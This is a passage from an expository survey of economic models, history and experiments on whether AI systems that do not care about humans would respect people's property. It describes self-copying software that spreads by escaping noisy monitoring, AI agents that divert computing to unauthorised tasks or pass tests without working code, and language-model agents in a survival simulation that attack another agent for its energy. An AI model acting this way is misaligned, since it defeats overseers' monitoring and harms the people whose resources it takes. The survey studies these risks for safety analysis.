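If an AI can get everything it wants without touching what humans have, humans lose nothing when talks fail (δ = 0), and Mohseni agrees that they stay as well off as before. But δ can be positive without violence. For example, an AI that outbids a town for a dam's electricity leaves people with less, whether or not it negotiates with them.

The model is somewhat inconsistent here. When talks fail, an AI that loses nothing in the conflict gets what it could make with all the resources, while humans keep part of their old welfare, but they can't both use the same land. One fix is to suppose that humans keep a share y of the resources. The AI then loses θy of its potential output, which counts towards γ. At full independence, γ equals y, so the AI will accept any human share smaller than the one people could hold without its consent. If xₕ is 0.1, people need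 to be able to defend slightly more than a tenth of the resources, rather than all of them. They could hold that share by force, or because taking it would be more trouble to the AI than it was worth.

Mohseni responds similarly to proposals that rely on institutions. Rights like those Salib and Goldstein propose can support trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the rules, and its gains from trade vanish as θ approaches 1. After that, a law binds the AI only if something enforces it. The enforcer could be another AI, whose care for humans then matters, or a constraint built into the AI, which is a form of alignment. If AI remains an obedient tool, the people who control it take its place in the bargain, and everyone else depends on how much those people care about them.

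The argument about enforcers leaves out AIs that uphold a law for their own benefit. In Assadi's account, these AIs protect human property because they fear for their own, even if they don't care about humans. The loss they fear is a fraction of their own wealth, so it doesn't shrink as they become more capable. This would prevent the fall in γ that Mohseni expects, but only while AIs can't safely exclude humans from the law's protection.

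## Market models in which AI diverts production

The law can protect people's property without ensuring that anyone uses it to make things people want. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which people own all the electricity and all the firms. They can end up with nothing to consume, even though no AI seizes anything or outbids anyone for energy.

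### Machines that copy their own software

Firms in the model use machines and electricity to make output. Each unit of output can become either a new machine or a consumer good. The supply of electricity is fixed. Machines last for one period, so the economy has to replace all of them before people can consume anything.

Suppose the supply is 100 megawatts, and H machines together make

400H / (H + 100)

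units of output. With 100 machines, each gets one megawatt and makes 2 units. One unit replaces the machine and people consume the other. They consume 100 units in all, which is the most this economy can sustain.

Each machine's software first uses the machine's output to make h copies of the machine, all running the same software, and then turns the rest into consumer goods. A machine with h = 1 replaces itself once. Firms decide how much electricity a machine gets and can unplug it, but they can't rewrite its software.

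Suppose a copying error produces a few machines with h = 1.01. If they get as much electricity as the others, they make 1% more copies in each generation, so they become a growing share of all machines even though they don't want anything and have no plan.

### When buyers can see the software

If buyers can read h exactly, machines with different software can sell at different prices. In the example, a megawatt sells for one unit of consumer goods. A firm with a normal machine earns 1 from consumer goods, spends 1 on electricity and sells the new machine for what it paid for the old one, so it breaks even.

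Suppose machines with h above 1 sell for nothing. A firm with an h = 1.01 machine can use it to make 0.99 units of consumer goods and 1.01 worthless copies, but the electricity costs 1. The firm would lose 0.01, so it leaves the machine unplugged. Ely and Szentes prove that such prices can keep the economy at its most efficient point.

Full visibility makes containment possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the prices also have to be right. If every machine sold for 1, the same as a unit of consumer goods, firms wouldn't care how a machine divided its output, and the variant would spread even though everyone could see what it was doing.

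If buyers can't see the software at all, every machine has the same price and gets the same electricity, and machines that make more copies displace the others. The only stable outcome in the example has 300 machines with a third of a megawatt each. Each makes one unit of output, which is just enough to replace it. Total output rises from 200 units to 300, while human consumption falls from 100 to zero.

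People still own the electricity, but its price is also zero because the software would turn any extra output into more machines. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) calls this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem, the standard result that a competitive market leaves no way to make one person better off without making another worse off.

### Why slight opacity is enough

In the intermediate case, buyers get a reading equal to the number of copies a machine has made plus a random error between −a and a. If a = 0.1, normal machines produce readings from 0.9 to 1.1. A reading in that range does not change buyers' beliefs, because they already believe that all machines are normal and attribute any difference from 1 to random error.

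Suppose buyers react as harshly as possible to any reading above 1.1 and scrap all the copies behind it. A variant's growth factor per generation is then

h × G(1 + a − h),

where G(x) is the probability that the error is at most x. For the table, errors become steadily rarer towards ±0.1, where they disappear.

| Copies per machine (h) | Chance that the reading looks normal | Growth per generation |
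|---|---|---|
| 1.005 | 99.9% | +0.4% |
| 1.01 | 99.5% | +0.5% |
| 1.02 | 98% | −0.04% |
| 1.05 | 87.5% | −8% |

Slightly greedy variants spread, while greedier ones die out. Cutting the number of extra copies from 0.01 to 0.005 halves the variant's advantage but cuts the chance of detection to a quarter. In the dam example, v and c would both shrink as the AI takes less, but c would shrink faster.

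Better monitoring doesn't remove this advantage. With a = 0.01, a machine that makes 1.0001 copies still spreads. Ely and Szentes prove that unless the software is perfectly visible, people consume nothing in the only stable equilibrium.

The theorem describes where the economy ends up but not how long it takes to get there. With a = 0.1, the variant that makes 1.01 copies would need at most about 2,800 generations to multiply a millionfold, which is less than eight years if a generation lasts a day. With a = 0.01, the variant that makes 1.0001 copies could need about 276,000 generations, or more than seven centuries. Precise monitoring could therefore protect people for a very long time, although the protection would be shorter if AIs copied themselves every few minutes.

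The result also depends on how the errors are distributed. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would produce an abnormal reading 5% of the time. Scrapping the copies whenever that happened would shrink its line by about 4% per generation. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that errors become smoothly rarer toward the edges of their range. This assumption is realistic for most measurements, but without it "the slightest opacity" is not always enough.

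### Cowen's objections

In a 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested three changes to an earlier draft of the model. The post has the same title as the paper, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*.

One proposed change was to drop constant returns to scale, the assumption that doubling all inputs doubles output. Cowen argued that rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. But the electricity in the model is fixed, so each additional machine already adds less output. This limits the number of machines to 300 without leaving anything for people. Even if each copy also became harder to make, a variant could still make slightly more copies than its rivals by leaving slightly less for consumption.

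Rising costs would help if copying required something scarce that people don't need. If a rare metal limited the economy to 100 machines, the output that couldn't become machines could still become consumer goods. As with Noah Smith's scarce chips, people would be safe as long as the metal remained the bottleneck.

Cowen also proposed richer contracts between people and machines. In the draft, as Cowen understood it, people who detected a variant could only destroy it. If machines respond to rewards, people could instead reward them for behaving. This drops the assumption that software follows a fixed rule. Dropping it is reasonable for an AI that plans ahead, but a contract would not change the behavior of a machine that makes 1.01 copies because of a copying error.

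People could, however, commit to a stricter rule. In the example with a = 0.1, suppose the law required firms to scrap a machine's copies whenever its reading exceeded 1.09. Normal machines would produce such a reading 0.5% of the time, and machines making 1.01 copies would do so 2% of the time. The variant's growth factor would be 1.01 × 0.98 ≈ 0.990, below the normal machines' 0.995, so its share of the machines would shrink, as would the share of any variant that made a smaller number of extra copies. Normal machines would have to make about 0.5% more copies to replace those that people scrapped.

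The market wouldn't adopt this rule by itself. When nearly all machines are normal, a reading of 1.09 is nearly always due to chance, so no buyer has a reason to pay less for a good machine. Ely and Szentes therefore show that prices alone can't contain the variants, but their result leaves open whether people could do so by other means.

Carefully directed rewards also matter in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, where natural selection favours full alignment if the rewards people give to aligned AIs make up for the copies of themselves that those AIs forgo. The incentive weakens when some of the rewards go to AIs that serve themselves.

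*The Selfish Machine* goes further and argues that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AIs, because intelligent buyers can select for traits such as docility, much as people did with domestic animals. This objection to the model holds only for traits that buyers can observe. It also draws attention to the model's assumption that nobody keeps a clean copy of the original software. A firm with such a copy could install it on new machines and would not depend on what the old ones passed on. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that AIs reproducing without human supervision could pose a grave danger.

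### Machines that police one another

Cowen's third suggestion was to consider variants that reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of humans. This removes the assumption that a variant can cut back only on consumer goods. It doesn't by itself protect people, since a variant that took from both consumption and other machines could outgrow one that took only from other machines. But interdependent machines might be able to discipline one another.

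Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, tests this possibility in an economy that AI agents run without human control. Some farms grow barley and others grow hops, so they must trade to make beer. Each farm divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. Farms that expand more pass on their "constitution", a short list of written principles, to more new farms.

Agents that simply share their beer lose out to selfish ones. Refusing to trade with selfish farms doesn't solve the problem for good, because a farm that shares but never checks its partners does at least as well as one that checks. Checking can therefore disappear, and selfish farms can then spread. Chassang proves that a stricter rule resists rare invaders. Its followers share, and they trade only with farms that share and apply the same rule.

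Farms that give humans half their beer outgrow selfish farms only while they make up more than two thirds of the population. Repeated mutations can eventually push them below that share, and in a large population they then almost never recover.

Chassang also ran simulations in which a language model made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. The farms started with an instruction to give humans at least half their beer, but the pragmatic farms could give 30% when a partner didn't commit to sharing.

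| Starting constitution | Share of beer that went to humans | Units of beer that went to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 14% | 2,371 |
| Share, and refuse selfish partners | 22% | 3,412 |
| Also refuse partners without a similar rule | 27% | 3,472 |
| Pragmatic version that relaxes the rules when sharing becomes rare | 33% | 4,334 |

The strictest farms rejected about a quarter of all trades, so there was less beer, but humans got a larger share of it. Under the first three constitutions, the share fell to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. The pragmatic version also declined but stayed ahead of the other two enforcing versions throughout.

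This is evidence that machines can delay the diversion of production rather than prevent it. The agents also had an advantage over the buyers in Ely and Szentes's model because each could read its partner's constitution before trading. Chassang adds that this kind of policing can't work if a few large producers no longer need to trade with anyone.

### Agents that divert computing capacity

In the models above, selection changes which software is common. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, instead keeps the AI's goal fixed and asks whether prices can restrain the AI. In the model, firms produce with human workers and AI. Each firm's owner gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity, which the agent can use for the firm's work or partly divert to an unauthorised task. A coding agent, for example, might use its capacity to pass tests without writing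 software that works.

The agent values both the firm's profit and a score from the unauthorised task. It chooses how much to divert by balancing the two:

m × γY/a = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Here a is the capacity the AI uses for the firm, b is the capacity it diverts, and Y is output. The exponent γ measures how strongly output depends on useful computing. The weight ψ applies to the score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops adding much to the score. The term m is the share of income that people can expect to keep after possible losses. The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit, and the right side is the gain in score.

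The more computing an AI diverts from production, the weaker its incentive to divert more, because useful computing becomes scarcer and its marginal return rises. Diversion also reduces the demand for workers, so wages fall and each remaining unit of useful computing earns more profit. With the values in Pinter's main example, halving useful computing would raise its marginal return by about 59% at the old wage, and by 74% once the resulting 13% fall in wages is included. Most of the restraint on diversion therefore comes from scarcity inside the firm, and the rest comes from lower wages, so workers bear part of the burden.

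### How a common loss weakens the restraint

An agent's unauthorised actions can also damage other firms, for instance through systems they share. Pinter assumes that total diversion X leads to a common loss with probability

q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. If the loss occurs, people keep only a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − (1 − ρ)q. The agent's score stays the same. More diversion by other agents therefore makes profit a less reliable reward and gives each agent more reason to divert.

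This can make expectations self-fulfilling. In Pinter's example, a common loss destroys 99% of output, and three levels of diversion are consistent with agents' expectations. The table gives output and income as percentages of what the economy would produce without diversion.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of a common loss | Output before any loss | Expected human income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
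| 35% | 83% | 92% | 16% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% | 1.5% |

If agents expect little diversion, their profits are fairly safe, so they divert little. If they expect a lot, their profits will probably be lost, which makes the score worth more to them, so they divert more. The middle outcome is unstable because a small error in expectations moves agents away from it.

Only one outcome is possible if

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1,

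where A is total capacity. The left side is 1.7 in the example. If a common loss destroyed half of output instead of 99%, it would be about 0.86 and there could be only one outcome. The feedback also disappears if a common loss reduces the agent's score in the same proportion as profit, which suggests that designers should avoid rewards that survive a disaster unharmed.

How much the agents divert also depends on the weight on the score, which is 0.023 in the example. At 0.018, agents might divert either nothing or about four fifths of their capacity, even though their goals are the same in both cases. Above about 0.027, high diversion is the only possible outcome.

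Competition among investors can lead firms to install more computing than is best for people. No single investor takes into account that when all firms install more, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable for the agents, and raise the risk of a common loss. In a milder example, firms install 1 unit of capacity when people would be best off with about 0.86. With two industries, the market can also install too little in one of them. If device makers install more AI, software can become scarce enough that agents in software firms divert less.

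Wages can fall even when diversion falls. In another of Pinter's examples, automation lowers workers' share of output from 65% to 55% while computing capacity stays fixed. Diversion falls from 11.4% to 6.6% of capacity and output rises by 5%, but wages fall by 11%.

### Asking AI models for the numbers

Nobody has measured most of the quantities in this model, so Pinter asked AI models to estimate some of them and chose the other values. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gave three assessments of an imaginary economy of 10,000 software firms over one year. They estimated how much capacity agents would divert if there were no risk of a common loss, how likely a loss would be if agents diverted 10% of it, and how much income would remain after one.

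The central estimates in all twelve assessments imply a single outcome with low diversion. Agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%. The risk of a loss raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points.

The AI models' estimates of diversion were already 1–6.5% without common risk, and Pinter's equations added very little, so the exercise isn't independent evidence that diversion would be low. The models' definitions of diversion also differed. The exercise is more informative about the feedback, which stays weak unless losses are much more likely or severe than in the central estimates.

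The AI models also described 36 scenarios. Each has a single outcome, but the chance of a common loss is about 68% in one and 83% in another. Pinter found a combination of values within one assessment's ranges that allows three outcomes, though no AI model proposed it.

### What prices can respond to

| | Ely and Szentes | Pinter |
|---|---|---|
| What is scarce | Electricity | Computing capacity and human labour |
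| Who chooses | Firms choose how much electricity to use, and fixed software divides the output | Owners hire workers, and an AI agent divides the computing capacity |
| What prices respond to | A noisy reading of how many copies a machine made | The scarcity of labour and useful computing |
| What spreads | Software that makes more copies | Nothing, because the agents' goals stay fixed |
| Outcome for people | No consumption unless buyers can see the software perfectly | Partial diversion, which may be low or high |

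Pinter's agents value profit, so prices can restrain them by making useful computing more profitable, and nobody has to identify which agent diverted anything. In Ely and Szentes's model, the software gives profit no weight, so prices work only through the firms that decide which machines to run, and those firms have to be able to tell the machines apart.

The restraint in Pinter's model could also weaken if agents could use diverted computing to copy themselves. Agents that put a higher weight on the unauthorised task would then spread, much as uncaring variants do in Mohseni's model, and the weight would rise instead of staying at 0.023. Firms could prevent this by choosing which agents to copy, if they could tell which ones diverted less.

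An agent that gave profit no weight would divert all its capacity, however profitable useful work became. An indifferent AI might still protect a firm's profit if that profit paid for its computing, but it would lose this incentive once it could get computing elsewhere.

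## Cases from history and biology

Some of the models above draw on historical cases. Thompson's game of payment in advance, for example, is based on trade between African villages and armed caravans. In each case in the table, a stronger party could take from a weaker one or keep dealing with it.

| Stronger and weaker party | What was scarce | What the weaker party supplied | What taking cost the stronger party | What happened |
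|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Native nations | Land | Furs at first, later little except the land | Wars, which it could hardly afford at first | Purchase by treaty, then more and more force |
| Caravans and villages in west central Africa | Ivory, rubber, beeswax, slaves | The work of hunting and gathering | Little, because few villagers had guns | Trade on credit, and some plunder |
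| Americans and their horses | Land for growing feed | Pulling power | Almost nothing | Numbers fell by almost 90% |
| Cells and their mitochondria | Materials inside the cell | Energy and parts for proteins | The loss of both | Almost all complex cells kept them |
| *Monocercomonoides* and its mitochondrion | Materials inside the cell | Nothing the cell still needed | Nothing | The mitochondrion disappeared |

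### Buying land or fighting for it

In its early years the United States had little money, had no standing army, and feared an invasion from Canada. Native nations were arguably stronger in battle. According to *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* (Carlos, Feir and Redish), the federal government had concluded by 1790 that buying land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson complained in 1792 that a war on behalf of a few intruders would cost other Americans a thousand times what the intruders' settlements were worth.

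Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, built an economic model of the choice between fighting and negotiating. Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, applies the model to wars between tribes and explains that both sides can gain from a deal if they would lose more by fighting than by negotiating, after allowing for the land that would change hands.

Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 units to either side, and settlers have a 70% chance of winning a war for it. The war would use up 30 units of the settlers' resources and 20 of the nation's. Settlers can expect 70 − 30 = 40 units from fighting, so they would pay up to 60 for the land. The nation can expect 30 − 20 = 10, so it would sell for anything above 10. The gap between those prices is the 50 units the war would destroy, so a deal makes sense if negotiating uses up less than that.

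| Situation | Most the settlers would pay | Least the nation would accept | Gap | Used up by negotiating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 10 | 50 | 25 | Deal |
| Settlers have a 90% chance of winning | 40 | −10 | 50 | 25 | Deal at a lower price |
| War uses up only 10 of the settlers' units | 40 | 10 | 30 | 25 | Deal, but only just |
| The same, and negotiating is harder | 40 | 10 | 30 | 35 | War |

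In this example, as the other side grows stronger, the price it must pay for the nation's land falls, until the nation would give up the land and 10 units more to avoid a war. The two sides still make deals however strong that side becomes. Deals end when war becomes cheaper or negotiation becomes harder.

This also fits the comparison of v − c with g. When the stronger side wants only the land, its gain from trade, g, is v minus the price. The value of the land, v, then cancels out of the comparison, and the stronger side takes the land if c, including the risk of defeat, is less than the price.

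### Why battles replaced treaties

Anderson and McChesney compared the numbers of treaties and battles over time. According to Reason's summary of their results, *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the mainly peaceful period to about 1830.

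The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* gives two reasons why settlers went from negotiating with Native American tribes to fighting them. Eastern tribes were mostly farmers, and their neighbours recognised their rights to particular land. On the Great Plains, tribes followed the bison and found it harder to enforce claims to land, which made negotiation harder. The more important reason was the standing army. Settlers once had to fight for land themselves or call on a local militia, but now they could ask Washington to send soldiers. The army's budget and its officers' careers also came to depend on fighting. In 1866 General Sherman complained that he didn't see how to "make a decent excuse for an Indian war".

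In the example, the settlers' losses may fall from 30 units to 10 only because taxpayers elsewhere bear the other 20. So war can become attractive to the people who want the land even if the war wastes as much as before.

The timing fits this explanation, but too much else changed to isolate the army's effect from the counts. Carlos and colleagues point out that the settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Railways crossed Native land, and the Supreme Court weakened Native nations' legal claim to it. Treaties also stopped partly because the House of Representatives resented having to fund agreements that only the Senate had approved, and Congress ended treaty-making in 1871.

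### What a treaty could hide

Counting treaties as trade makes the early period look more voluntary than it was. The removal of the Cherokee to Oklahoma, for example, was based on the Treaty of New Echota, which only a small group of Cherokee signed in 1835 and which was invalid under both Cherokee and American law. In 1851 more than 100 nations in California signed 18 treaties agreeing to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties after California's senators objected that some of the land the nations were to keep contained minerals, and the nations lost their land without payment.

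Native nations also had only one legal buyer for their land, because from 1790 federal law recognised only purchases made by treaty with the United States. Competing buyers might have raised the price, much as competing AIs might bid for human labour, but the buyers had agreed not to compete.

Wood (1992) tested how military strength affected these treaties in *The elasticity of force* and concluded that the government used its strength to pay less. Carlos and colleagues found that a nation was more likely to cede land once settlers had moved into a neighbouring county, even in small numbers. They also cite a study of treaties and later land agreements, which found that the language grew harsher over the century. If property rights had been secure, greater demand for the land should have improved the terms instead.

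Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, add a stage before the bargaining. Settlers choose how much violence to use, the Native nation chooses how strongly to resist, and only then do the settlers make an offer. If the nation refuses, the two sides go to war. In this model, settlers lower the price through violence, which includes threats and settling in ways that drive off game animals or spread disease. Outside support that makes resistance easier reduces the violence and raises the price.

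This theoretical model describes how a stronger side can, before negotiating, worsen the other side's disagreement point, which is what that side gets if talks fail. An AI could do the same to people without violence, by buying up their suppliers or making people dependent on its services.

### Trading with armed caravans

In the late nineteenth century, European merchants on the coast of Angola bought ivory, rubber and beeswax from the interior. Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, went inland to collect them. *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) explains that these caravans could often rob a village instead of paying because they controlled the supply of guns, could choose weak targets and could escape to the coast. The villagers could refuse to trade with a caravan that had robbed them, but that wouldn't stop it from robbing them again.

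Having little to steal protected the villagers. They left the rubber in the forest and asked for payment first, usually in things they soon used up, such as alcohol, tobacco and cloth. The trader then waited months or years for the rubber. The debt gave the trader a reason to keep the villagers alive and to punish other caravans that attacked them.

Credit worked badly where a village's wealth was livestock and slaves, because a caravan could take those at once. Suppose robbing such a village is worth 6 units to a caravan, and trade on credit is worth 10 after a delay. A caravan with a discount factor of 0.9 values the trade at 9 and chooses it, while one with a discount factor of 0.5 values it at 5 and robs the village. Villages responded by demanding tribute from caravans that came to trade. In this example, the patient caravan would pay up to 3 units. If three caravans in four were patient,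 tribute could bring in up to 9 units for every robbery, which might make up for some or all of the loss.

Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers. They rarely mention credit in the first half of the nineteenth century but often do in the second, after Portugal had banned the slave trade in Angola and the caravans had turned to ivory, rubber and wax. The theory predicts this change, since credit protects only goods that villagers have yet to gather. By the end of the century, Angola exported almost $4 million a year of goods from the remote interior.

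Credit may also have spread because trade was growing and hunters needed supplies before they set out. Leeson doesn't count how many caravans traded and how many plundered. The travellers' reports couldn't provide a reliable count, because many of the travellers were traders themselves and destroyed villages left no accounts of their own. The evidence shows that credit sometimes let weak producers trade with people who could have robbed them, but not that those producers were usually safe.

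People can sometimes be forced to produce goods that don't exist yet. In the neighbouring Congo Free State, agents of King Leopold II of Belgium held villagers' relatives hostage until the villagers had gathered enough rubber. The agents stayed to enforce their demands, whereas Leeson's caravans moved on. An AI that could watch people all the time would be more like Leopold's agents.

### Horses after the tractor

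Horses could never bargain, so their case mainly illustrates what happens to a population that others support for its work. The historian Lowenstein uses it as an analogy for people's future alongside AI. According to Lowenstein's research, the number of horses, ponies and donkeys in the United States fell from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million by 1970.

Some nineteenth-century observers predicted this fall much too early, expecting canals, railways or even bicycles to make horses unnecessary. Railways did replace horses over long distances, but they also carried so much more freight and so many more passengers that demand for short journeys by horse rose. The number of horses kept growing until machines could do nearly all of their work. Even then the change took decades, because farms needed better roads, trucks and combine harvesters before they could give up their horses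 and mules.

The history of horses weakens Tabarrok's argument that people have kept earning through two centuries of machines taking over their jobs. In 1900, someone could have made a similar argument about horses, which were more numerous than ever despite losing one job after another to machines. Past growth in demand for horses was a poor guide to future demand once machines could do nearly all their work. Human work may be different because people can learn new jobs that horses couldn't, but past growth alone doesn't show whether it is.

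Lowenstein stresses the land that horses needed for feed. Americans had no ill will toward horses, and many were fond of them, but not fond enough to keep growing feed for 25 million animals whose work no longer justified it. A modest amount of care seems to have kept horses in existence, but at only 3 million, about an eighth of their former number.

The analogy is weakest on ownership. Unlike people, horses owned no land, couldn't save and had no say in how many foals their owners bred. The fall in horse numbers is therefore good evidence about what happens to labour that is no longer worth its upkeep, but not about whether a stronger party would respect the property of people whose work it no longer needed.

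### Partners inside a cell

Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began to live inside another cell more than a billion years ago. In most complex cells, they use oxygen to release energy from food. Mohseni notes that they have persisted even though most of their genes moved to the host cell's nucleus, which put the host in control of them. They have survived because the host needs them, but they can no longer live independently. Similarly, an AI in Mohseni's model may give people just enough to keep them working.

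*Monocercomonoides* is a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of animals such as chinchillas, where there is very little oxygen. Its ancestors had a mitochondrion, but in 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that it has none, making it the first complex cell known to lack one. Other microbes from places with little oxygen, such as the parasite *Giardia*, also get no energy from their mitochondria, but they keep a shrunken version that makes iron-sulphur clusters, small components that many proteins need. An ancestor of *Monocercomonoides* acquired genes from bacteria for making these clusters elsewhere in the cell, so it no longer needed the mitochondrion.

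*Giardia* is the more encouraging comparison for people. The host kept its supplier, although in a much reduced form, because it still needed the supplier for one essential job. If AIs came to need people for only a few physical tasks, those tasks might protect some people for a long time. They would not necessarily protect billions, or let people live as they do now.

Once a lineage of cells no longer needed its mitochondria, natural selection stopped removing mutations that damaged them, and the lineage could lose them without any intent or conflict. Such a loss seems to be rare, but that is only weak reassurance about AI, because a cell can acquire a substitute only by chance, while companies are spending heavily to automate the work that machines still need people for.

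### How far the comparisons reach

These cases show that armed traders can find it profitable to pay in advance, and that a government that buys land can turn to taking it. They don't show how often such things happen, because nobody chose them at random. Writers who expect an AI to take control pick conquered peoples and unwanted horses, while those who expect restraint pick traders who found a way to deal with bandits. Both groups could add more cases. Those who expect restraint could cite dogs, which have lost much of their work in herding and hunting but are still very common because people like them. Examples from biology are biased toward partnerships that lasted, because these are easy to find in living cells, while many that failed have left no trace.

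Estimating how often the stronger side takes control would require a list of encounters between unequal parties, chosen without regard to outcome. The American case comes closest to a useful comparison, because the same government dealt with many nations as conditions changed. But the nations it met later also lived in different places and had different economies, so even there the cause is hard to isolate.

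An AI could multiply faster than any of the human conquerors. The settler population of the United States doubled about every 25 years between 1780 and 1870, which was fast enough to overturn the balance of power. An AI can copy itself as soon as it has chips to run on. Native nations had generations to make alliances, buy guns and learn how the United States bargained, but people facing an AI might have only a few years.

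Conquerors also often needed the people they conquered. The Spanish in Mexico and Peru relied on Indigenous people to work the mines and pay tribute, which gave the Spanish a reason to keep communities going, though not to treat them well. Settlers in the United States mostly did their own farming or used enslaved Africans, and they wanted Native nations' land rather than their labor. The American case, which turned out badly for Native nations, is closer in this respect to that of an AI with its own robots.

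Other differences favour people. Native nations had no part in shaping what the settlers wanted, and the villagers couldn't inspect a caravan's plans before it set out. People build AIs, choose how to train them and can test them before giving them control of anything. But that advantage helps only if the training and the tests work, and we can't learn whether they do from cases in history or biology.

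## Experiments and observations

An experimenter can change one thing at a time, such as how much people gain from theft, and see what they do, which is rarely possible when studying history. Economists have run such experiments with people since the 1990s. More recently, other researchers have put language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, into situations where energy or other supplies run short.

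### People who can produce or take

*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports 24 experiments with 279 people that tested Hirshleifer's model of production and conflict. Each person in a pair divided their effort between producing and fighting over what the pair produced. Most choices were close to the model's predictions for people who care only about their own earnings. Pairs who stayed together for many rounds cooperated slightly more than people who kept changing partners.

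According to Duffy and Kim's *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (2003), people in that study also produced less when the rules made fighting more effective, and under some rules the poorer member of a pair narrowed the income gap. *An Experimental Test of a Predator-Prey Model of Conflict* (1997) also varied how effective attack was against defence. Over eight periods, people's choices moved clearly towards the model's predictions.

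In *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues (2013) gave pairs of people a way to avoid fighting. In each period, each person received the same number of points, which they could keep as income or spend on conflict. If neither spent anything on conflict, both kept all their points. Otherwise, a lottery chose a winner, with each person's chance equal to their share of the conflict spending, and the winner decided how much of the loser's income to take. Two people who care only about money should each spend half their points on conflict.

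The 76 subjects played ten periods against random opponents and ten against the same opponent.

| | Random opponents | Same opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Points spent on conflict | 63% | 38% |
| Share of the loser's income that winners took | 98% | 81% |
| Periods in which neither side spent anything on conflict | 0.3% | 26% |

Against random opponents, spending on conflict rose from 52% of points in the first period to 72% in the last. Someone who cared only about expected earnings would have had no reason to spend more than half, whatever they expected their opponent to do. Spending rose because people who had the lower chance of winning in one period spent more in the next, while those who had the higher chance didn't spend less.

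The average for fixed opponents combines two different groups. Of the 38 pairs, 25 never had a peaceful period and spent 55% of their points on conflict. The other 13 were at peace for almost eight out of ten periods. Five of these pairs started peacefully. The other eight fought first, and reached peace only after a period in which one side had spent nothing on conflict and left itself defenceless. If the winner then took relatively little, peace followed 44% of the time, compared with 6% if the winner took more, though these two rates are based on only 33 cases.

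Repetition could help in this experiment because both sides started every period equally strong. In the experiment by McBride and Skaperdas, where winning brought a lasting advantage, caring more about the future led to more fighting. An AI that could permanently disarm people would also gain a lasting advantage by winning, so the 13 peaceful pairs give little reason to expect restraint from it.

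### Making theft pay less than work

Duffy and Kim studied larger groups, in which each person chose in every round whether to be a producer or a predator. Producers also chose how much of their time to spend on defence. Let p be the share of people who are predators and d the share of time that producers spend on defence. Producers then keep this fraction of what they make:

1 / (1 + θP/D).

Here P = p/(1 − p) is the number of predators per producer, D = d/(1 − d) is the ratio of defence to production, and θ measures how effective predators are. If D is above θ, producing pays better and everyone should produce. If D is below θ, everyone should steal. The two pay equally well when D = θ, and in equilibrium

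p = d = θ/(1 + θ).

With θ = 1, half of all people would be predators. Duffy and Kim used θ = 3.4, which gives 77%, or seven people in a group of ten after allowing for the limited choices available.

Three groups of ten played for 30 rounds. In the last ten rounds, on average, slightly more than seven people were predators. Producers spent 56% of their time on defence, less than the model's 70%. In one group, producers spent only 29%. Twice in that group, all ten people chose to steal, so there was nothing to take.

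In three more groups, an eleventh person set the level of defence for all producers and earned the same as a producer. These people learned to choose about 80%, and the number of predators fell to an average of 0.6 in the last ten rounds. In the model's equilibrium, ten people together earn $5.43 a round without such an authority and $12 with one, even though they then spend four fifths of their time on guard.

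This supports the idea that raising c, the cost of taking, can stop theft without making anyone kinder. But the conditions were favourable. The authority's pay depended on the producers, and a predator who gave up stealing could produce as well as anyone else. Predators also couldn't run the producers' business without them, whereas an AI with its own machines might be able to.

People also come to experiments with habits that an AI might lack. *Security of Property as a Public Good* compared subjects in Austria, Mexico, Mongolia, South Korea and the United States, and found that those from countries with more trust were at first more likely to refrain from theft. In *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict*, people could form groups and pool their resources, but this didn't lead to more cooperation and may have increased conflict. That is a reason to doubt that AIs left to form their own alliances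 would use them to protect property.

### Language models that run out of energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid, by letting language models choose the agents' actions. In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food on the grid. Staying still used one unit per step and moving used two. Each agent could share energy with the other, or kill the other and take its energy.

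| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy (not told it was a game) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

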